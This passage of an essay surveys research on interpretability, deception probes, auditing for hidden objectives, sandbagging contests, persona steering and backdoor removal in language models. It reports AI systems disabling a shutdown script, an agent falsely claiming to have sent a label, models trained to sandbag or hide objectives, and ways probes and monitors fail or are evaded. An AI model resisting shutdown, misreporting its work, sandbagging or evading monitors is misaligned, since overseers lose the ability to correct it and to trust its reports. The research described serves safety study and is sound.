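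If the 99.9 per cent refers to average performance on ordinary text, the missing 0.1 per cent could be a small inaccuracy everywhere or everything the model does in one rare kind of situation. In the second case, the reduced model might lose a hidden trigger, but it might equally lose its ability to refuse a rare and dangerous request. Developers would have to test the reduced model as a new model.

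### The turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for organising research around proxy tasks. Researchers first choose a safety goal, such as detecting deception in future models, then look for a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards it. His example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't identify its situation as a test, and adjusting the model's activations worked better than more elaborate methods.

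The team had learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It could measure how closely an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations, and it found ways to reduce the error. But nobody knew what a given error meant, or how small it had to be for the results to be trustworthy. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

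The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown did, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some coding models occasionally resisted even then. The team's approach took little effort and convincingly explained behaviour that somebody had already noticed, but finding a danger that has not yet shown itself is a different problem.

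The team is content with strategies that either ignore the messy part of a network or bound its effects. Ignoring the messy part means assuming the third premise, while proving a bound on the harm it can do would establish that premise.

The team acknowledges that proxy tasks have their own risks. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons about lying could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

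A critic writing in 2026 made the broader complaint that research of this kind tries to meet two standards, learning how the model works and improving some safety measure, and may meet neither. Work on internals is slow, but under the new approach it has to compete with simple methods that ignore internals. The critic predicted that an improved score would become the only recognised form of progress. The critic's example was a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its makers admit they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may describe things that aren't there.

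The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know it to find it. An explanation can also be useful if it predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. It is less clear whether researchers will choose tasks like these when easier ones are available.

### Why some researchers still want full understanding

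Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks fully, the goal that Nanda's team had dropped. Gao (2025) gives two main reasons, again as a personal view, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

First, some hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is scheming against its developers, are very hard to distinguish by observing its behaviour. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by adding lines that print a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the running program and often sees at once that she was wrong about things she had never thought to question. This is an argument against the second premise, because people who misunderstand a network may look for the wrong states.

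Gao's second reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have some idea which changes will break it, but those who found it by trial and error may get no warning before it fails. Gao thinks that many pragmatic methods are certain to break eventually, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

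Gao admits that researchers have a long way to go. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that people can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. But he sees rapid progress on those. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out the behaviour. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

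As he points out, the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 work explained an existing model. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to interpret than the circuits the team selected. The team next hopes to build a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

In a comment on the essay, one reader questioned whether the goal makes sense, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Gao might reply that being able to answer any particular question, given time, is enough. But the reader argued that to be certain of even one answer, a researcher must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. So a complete explanation of one circuit still depends on something like the third premise. If the researcher settles for good but inconclusive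 evidence about the rest of the model, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that partial methods may work only for a limited time, since selecting models for good probe readings also selects for models that evade the probe. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal, and might make their tools harder to evade. Gao says that full understanding may be impossible, but he defends pursuing it as a bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

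### Useful and sufficient

These writers often seem further apart than they are because the claim that partial understanding makes AI safer gets confused with the claim that it is enough. Even the first claim was once disputed. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, opens with a sceptic who says that interpretability work was not yet useful and left much of models' performance unexplained. By late 2025, neither Nanda nor Gao doubted that partial methods had some value, but neither claimed that they were enough to guarantee safety.

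None of the authors discusses the three premises as such, but their arguments commit them to something like the following.

| | Only dangerous states need to be visible and correctable | People can specify and recognise them | What nobody examines is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah | wants a complete set of features instead | doubtful without understanding the parts first | not needed if the set is complete |
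| Smith | takes no position | only if the model represents them explicitly | does not follow from a clean list of features |
| Amodei | wants a broad test for many kinds of problem | expects this for most problems | leaves open |
| Nanda and his team | near-complete understanding is unnecessary | yes, but not with high reliability | a guess that nobody can currently prove |
| Gao | people also need to know why a method works | doubtful when behaviour is ambiguous or models change | not needed if understanding is complete |

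Nanda can recommend probes without accepting the third premise because he claims only that they reduce risk. Anyone who claimed that probes were enough to make a model safe would need that premise, however accurate the probes were. Even if Gao is right that full understanding would make safety methods last longer, it doesn't follow that safety requires it, or that researchers will achieve it in time.

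*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the dispute between Nanda and Gao to the lack of an agreed end goal. This explanation has some merit. One critic of the DeepMind team's change of direction complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve the problem of misaligned AI. Others answered that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that these could still reduce the risk substantially. Better measurements of how much a tool explains would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides want different amounts of safety.

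The field of AI control, which has little to do with control theory, develops safeguards that are meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. This work mostly assumes that nobody can tell what the model is thinking, and relies instead on showing that the model can't cause certain kinds of harm. If that conclusion is right, the unexamined part can't cause those harms either, and the third premise holds for them without anyone understanding what that part does.

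## Experiments on detecting specified dangers

The second of the three premises is the easiest to test. Researchers take a model they know is lying or hiding something, usually because they instructed or trained it to, and count how often a detector flags it. In the best of these tests, detectors flag nearly every case. The results get worse when the danger differs from the examples used to build the detector, and they also depend on the alarm threshold the researchers choose.

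### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a network's activations into a single score. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one layer for one token, the score is

s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b.

Training on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, sets the weights w and the offset b without changing the network. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b so that this probability is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones.

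One widely used deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describes how to build it. Researchers instruct a model to be honest or to deceive, then give it a simple factual statement with the last five words missing. They record the activations at the last five tokens of the truncated statement and train the probe to tell the two instructions apart. They score a whole reply by averaging the probe's scores on its tokens.

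Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Cooney and colleagues run the probe on ordinary chat replies and set the threshold at the score that 1 per cent of them exceed. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that raise an alarm, is then 1 per cent, but only for replies like those used to set the threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) instead counts any probability above 0.5 as a lie, which doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

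Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still do badly at the threshold an operator would use.

### Lies told on instruction

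Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues knew they were looking for deception, but they tested their probe in scenarios its training examples didn't include. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the second figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold so that 1 per cent of individual tokens exceeded it, rather than 1 per cent of whole replies. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies. Since it caught fewer than before, the correction must have raised the threshold, so the original must have allowed false alarms on more than 1 per cent of replies. The AUROC doesn't depend on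 the threshold, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

Probes can also fail when only the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found this in probes that had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks. Training on several styles largely solved the problem, with average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. However, a developer can apply this remedy only if she can guess which kinds of variation matter.

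A worse problem arises if two quantities always coincide in the training examples. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest answers may track either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth probes trained this way had an AUROC near zero at the final layer when models answered falsely, meaning they ranked true and false almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases had a perfect AUROC of 1. The activations still contained the information when models answered falsely, but honest examples alone weren't enough to identify the pattern that carried it, just as a recording in which x₂ stays at zero isn't enough to identify the hidden factor.

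### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, investigated whether detectors that catch instructed lies also catch lies that a model has learned in training. They trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour and taught them to deny it. One kind of model treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

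Cooney and colleagues compared several detectors, including the probe described above. They also built one that reads the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?". A third checks how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions, looking for a pattern that indicates lying. As a baseline, they used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions from models instructed to lie or be honest.

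The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the "did you lie" answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

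The first probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, so a better threshold would probably have recovered part of the loss. But finding that threshold would have required labelled lies of the new kind.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also produced the hidden belief about gender with written instructions instead of training. The first probe still performed near chance, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. The second reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

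A fourth detector was a separate language model that read everything, including the tested model's written reasoning. It did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where this reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other tools, but that nobody can yet use them to say with 95 per cent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

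### Searching for an unknown behaviour

An auditor may know only that something could be wrong with a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers in training, even where its preferences were mistaken. They also trained it to refuse to admit this objective. This appears to be the exercise that Amodei cited, in which several teams searched for a flaw and more than one found it. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence that the model had the objective among the strongest in the field, because the model also followed preferences that the researchers had left out of its training. But the search included no harmless models as decoys, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that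 had none.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such searches. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or secret loyalty to a country. The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model has a hidden behaviour, but not what it is. It questions the model, with or without extra tools, and then submits ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

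With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second language model write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as a chat assistant.

Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than this. Sparse autoencoders made little difference for any type of model, and adjusting models' activations to make them more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

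The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80 per cent of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

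### A contest over sandbagging

A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags may get too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless decoys. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

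The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training a large model to imitate a smaller model's answers unless a password was present. Oak's password was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, which few people would think to check. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

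| Model | What it did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, which probably exaggerated the percentages. The team suspected Yew largely because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better. In an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers had learned from explicit instructions to underperform and the harmless models did not behave oddly, the team had not mistaken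 any harmless model for a sandbagger.

The blue team's probes were trained on true and false statements, so the contest tested them on a different kind of danger. On many tests, the probes gave clearly higher scores to Cedar than to a trusted model. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when the password restored its full performance. But the probes also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended, and they never detected Oak's sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team would have done somewhat better by relying on the probes more, but during the contest it had little basis for deciding which readings to trust.

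Training worked better. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and checked how much its performance on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. Training would also have exposed Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges would have risen by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try this. Harmless models sometimes improve too, however. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it, since unexpected improvement in a harmless model does no damage unless somebody treats it as proof of sandbagging.

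### Deciding what counts as deception

All these percentages depend on the labels being correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to achieve a goal by deliberately making somebody believe something false.

Deceptive intent is hard to detect because a reflex can look like a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it doesn't plan to do so the way a poker player plans a bluff. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This might be deliberate concealment or a habit of writing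 harsher summaries for some people. A detector of deceptive intent should flag only deliberate concealment, but we can't tell from the summaries which it is.

Roleplay causes a similar problem. In one benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. In its reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The same flaw may affect one of the scenarios used to test the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and then lie to its boss about it.

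A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said so.

Mistaken labels can make a lie detector's score too low or too high. If 20 per cent of the "lies" in a test are honest mistakes, a perfect detector will seem to miss 20 per cent of the lies. A detector that only recognises roleplay could score very well on a benchmark where many of the "lies" are roleplay.

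Researchers can avoid some of this by using only cases in which a model writes down its intention to deceive. But Nanda's team warned that a probe that succeeds on those cases may respond only to explicit talk of deception. Researchers can also plant a belief in a model, but they still have to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues tested an earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was female, and it assumed the user was male in 23 per cent of cases.

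Smith and colleagues also point out that testing lie detectors is circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it really believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Tests can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and a detector's success on these doesn't show how it would do on better-hidden ones. They claim only that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that detectors will fail on it.

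#### Labels based on behaviour

A test can check only whether a model's report matches what it did, regardless of its intentions. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and added pressure, such as a faulty tool, a limited number of searches or a threat to the agent's future use. Nobody instructed the agents to lie. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file with the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It received a higher task-completion score than another agent that admitted the problem.

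A judge model labelled each report by comparing it with the record of what the agent had seen and done. These labels are much easier to check than claims about intentions, though they may cover false statements that were careless rather than strategic.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on the labelled transcripts and some artificial ones, so the probes were meant to detect the kinds of misleading report in that training data. They describe this test of the probes as preliminary.

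The researchers replayed every transcript through a single smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents themselves. Outsiders could use this method even when a company doesn't give them access to a model's internals. But the probe can't detect anything in the agent that left no trace in the transcript.

### Looking for something rare

Even a very good probe will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous exchanges are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million exchanges are dangerous, and a probe catches 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It will catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous exchanges but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

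An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 95. The odds began at about 1 to 100,000, so even this strong evidence raises them only to about 1 to 1,050. Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged about one harmless exchange in 105,000. A developer would have to run the detector on roughly 315,000 exchanges known to be harmless, without a single alarm, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was this accurate.

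Most planned uses of probes therefore involve a second check. If this check also catches 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 100 false alarms and 9 real cases remain. A person could read all of them in a day or two. This estimate again depends on the two checks failing in different cases. If double negatives mislead both checks, many more false alarms will get through.

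A detector that caught only 20 per cent at the same false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 2 real ones in the same million exchanges. Long tasks make the problem worse. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested took 16 turns on average, and if each turn has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 15 per cent of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

A low catch rate may still be useful if the danger repeats. If all ten dangerous exchanges come from the same hidden behaviour and the weaker detector has a 20 per cent chance of catching each, it has about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one (again assuming independence). One confirmed case might be enough for the developer to investigate the model, provided somebody recognises it among the thousands of false alarms. This doesn't help if the first dangerous exchange causes irreversible harm.

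### From planted dangers to natural ones

An engineer could test a sensor by planting a danger in her machine, such as a part with a known growth factor of 1.1. If the sensor doesn't respond, she knows that it can miss such a part. If it does, she still doesn't know whether the machine already contained a different growing part that the sensor can't detect.

Failures in these experiments are therefore easier to interpret than successes. Cedar proves that a model can underperform without a determined team finding signs of it in the transcripts, so anyone who claims that reading transcripts is enough has to explain why real cases will be easier. They may well be easier, because the red team trained Cedar to underperform directly, whereas a model that developed the habit by itself might have to reason about when to underperform, and might do so in writing. But Taylor and colleagues warn that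 real sandbaggers may resist being trained out of the habit in ways that Cedar and Oak didn't, so the method that worked best in the contest might work less well in real cases.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool finds it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only yes or no, even when asked to explain. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The more a model's abilities recovered, the better a standard tool for reading intermediate layers uncovered its rule. A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from another collection.

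Damage of this kind could make a planted behaviour harder to find than a natural one. A planted behaviour can also be easier to find, because training on documents about a behaviour sometimes leaves traces of the subject in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. These comparisons used small models, with one or two billion parameters, and the results are correlations. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a catch rate measured on one set of models with planted behaviours would hold for another set, let alone for dangers nobody planted.

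Adding more planted models to a test won't settle whether a detector would catch the dangers that arise in ordinary training. A thousand planted models would give a precise catch rate for models made that way, but they wouldn't be a random sample of those dangers. Nobody can draw such a sample yet, because nobody has a list of the dangers. Planted models are good for comparing detectors and finding their weaknesses, and a detector that works on behaviours planted in many different ways deserves more trust than one that works on a single kind. Training can also weaken a detector that once worked, intentionally or not.

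If a developer runs a well-tested probe on a new model and gets no alarms, she has some evidence against the dangers the probe was built to find. This evidence is stronger the more closely those dangers, if present, would resemble the planted ones used to test the probe. For dangers she never specified, she needs either a method that looks for anything unusual or a separate argument that what the probe doesn't read is benign.

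## Experiments on correcting a model without full command of it

Detecting a dangerous state does little good unless the developer can correct it. The matching condition in control theory is stabilizability. For a language model, it would mean that the developer can correct every trait that can lead to harm, even if she can't adjust the others.

Researchers have tried many corrections. Even when a correction gives a good result on the trait it targeted, it may have removed only the visible sign of a disposition. It may also have disturbed other traits, so researchers need to check the rest of the model too.

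### What a developer can change

Nosrati and colleagues sort corrections by whether they act on the prompt, the activations or the weights. A prompt is an ordinary input. A change to the activations alters the model's state while it runs, and once the developer stops applying it, it has no further effect except through the text already written. Further training changes the weights, which changes the equations that govern how the state develops.

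Nosrati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, as a control loop. The model is the system being controlled, the ratings are the feedback signal, and the training algorithm is the controller. This controller stops acting when training stops, whereas an engineer's controller keeps correcting for as long as the machine runs.

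In a linear system, the matrices A and B determine which modes the inputs can reach, but which traits can be brought out in a language model also depends on the steering method. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited open-weight models and found some traits that the standard steering method could not bring out. A steering direction taken from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could still recover such a trait. A developer who fails to produce a trait therefore can't conclude that nobody else can.

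### Adding a direction

The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get the persona vector v. When the model is in use, they replace the activations h at some layer with h + α·v, where a negative α suppresses the trait.

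Subtracting the vector doesn't change the weights, so the disposition remains if the developer switches the correction off. *Persona Vectors* also proposed preventative steering, which is meant to stop a model from acquiring the trait at all. The researchers add the vector while the model trains on data that would teach the trait. Suppose the data would push the activations 3 units along v. If the researchers supply those 3 units themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the model should be free of the trait once they remove the vector.

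Supporters of preventative steering pointed out that it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals of harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), which raised the share of answers showing the trait from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. They then repeated the training with the vector added at various strengths. The last column gives the share of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, that got a harmful answer.

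| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait expression at the greatest strength | Successful attacks, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
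| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the fall in successful attacks came at steering strengths where over 96 per cent of answers still showed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the steering mostly undid damage that the hallucination data had done to the models' refusals. The sycophancy vector, however, made attacks on Llama slightly more successful. On the larger Qwen model it left the HarmBench result unchanged, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

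MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the strength varied, and the answers stayed coherent. Somebody who checked only those two things would have seen no side effects at all. (Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

### Limiting drift along one direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an axis in a model's activations that separates its usual manner from the other characters it can play. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average when the model answered as itself. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to the helpful assistant its developers trained.

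In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. One model that had drifted encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's next position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on that message rather than on where the model was before. The drift therefore looks more like a response to a steady push than like an unstable mode, which would feed on itself, although the simulated user was also reacting to the model. In one conversation, ordinary how-to questions brought a model back after a jailbreak had led it to play a dealer in inside information.

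To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, each capped layer applies

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. With τ = 5, a position of 8 stays as it is and a position of 3 moves up to 5. Unlike a persona vector of fixed strength, the cap does nothing until the model strays.

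Lu and colleagues tested the cap on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time. The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

One reason may be that the axis doesn't measure harm. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The cap also leaves the weights unchanged, so the capacity to play the demon remains. Lu and colleagues note that some of the assistant persona may be in the weights without showing explicitly in the activations.

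The four benchmarks also missed a side effect in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, where 1 would mean the same direction. The model's average position in ordinary use was above the cap's threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter normal replies in those languages, and would shift them most in the languages with the least text on the web.

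Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how much worse those replies would become, and they relied on unchecked machine translation. But they found that steering towards the assistant works outside English. At the strongest setting they report, it reduced clearly harmful answers to a jailbreak from 51 to 23 per cent across nine languages.

### When the correction changes the readings

The cap is feedback in the engineering sense, since it measures a position and corrects it in proportion to the shortfall. A developer who measures the position after the cap has acted will never see it below τ, however far it would have fallen without the cap. This limits the position's use as a warning signal in deployed models, which Lu and colleagues suggest. When they replayed the insider-dealing conversation with the cap on, the position stayed in its normal range throughout, as the cap is designed to ensure.

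The separation principle let an engineer design the estimator and the controller independently, but only because the controller affected the sensors through the state alone. Suppose the correction u also moves the sensor directly, so that y = C·x + D·u, while the observer still expects C·x. Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's now gives

e(t+1) = (A − LC)·e(t) − L·D·u(t).

The estimation error now depends on the correction, as it did with the earlier errors in the engineer's model, so two designs that work separately may fail when combined.

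In the two-state example, with K = (0.4, 0) and L = (1, 0), the visible quantity x₁ is multiplied by 0.8 at each step if D is zero and the estimate is accurate. With D = 1, the factor for the slowest part of the combined motion is 0.94. With D = 2, it reaches 1 and x₁ stops shrinking, because each correction lowers the reading so much that the observer's estimate settles at half the true value of x₁. The controller's correction, based on that estimate, is just large enough to stop x₁ from growing. If D is any larger, x₁ grows, even though the controller and the observer are both sound designs.

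An engineer who knows D can subtract D·u from the reading and restore the separation. Similarly, the developer can record the position just before the cap changes it. But Lu and colleagues cap 8 or 16 consecutive layers, so she gets a clean reading only at the first. Every later capped layer receives activations that the cap has already altered.

After training, there is usually no way to adjust a probe for the change in the model's weights, because nobody has a formula for how that change shifts the probe's readings. A lower probe score could mean that the danger has gone, or that the network now represents it differently. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. If training makes a model better at recognising a test, its score can improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

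### Planted behaviour after further training

Researchers have planted triggers in models to find out whether further training removes the behaviour behind them.

The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Anthropic says the deception persisted despite its "best efforts at alignment training". *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke the misbehaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If so, it would have made the models appear better behaved without removing their disposition to misbehave. Three months after *Sleeper Agents*,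 Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when such models were about to misbehave.

Later experiments had more mixed results. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors, meaning harmful actions tied to a trigger, in a small model that uses tools. For example, a mention of Reykjavik might lead the model to transfer money. They then played a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but who plants a second, known backdoor and removes it through training, hoping that the first disappears too.

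Simply planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger came to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to drop the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the first. The first backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to announce the trigger and decline.

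These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*, since the models, triggers and corrective training all differed. They show that unrelated training can disturb a planted behaviour but doesn't always. Backdoors planted together were harder to remove. Planting the second backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of them, though training a model to drop one known backdoor in a group also removed 52 of 60 others.

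Part of a backdoor can remain after a successful correction. Huang and colleagues examined one corrected model with a tool that shows which words the intermediate layers favour, and still found traces of the old trigger. A trigger that the model still detects but does not act on is harmless for the moment, but the rerouted backdoors show that later training can connect it to a new action.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) propose a way to edit the weights directly when the defender knows the trigger. They compare activations with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction b, then change the weights so that the edited layers no longer write along b. In their models, b overlapped considerably with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so simply deleting it made the models more willing to comply with such requests.

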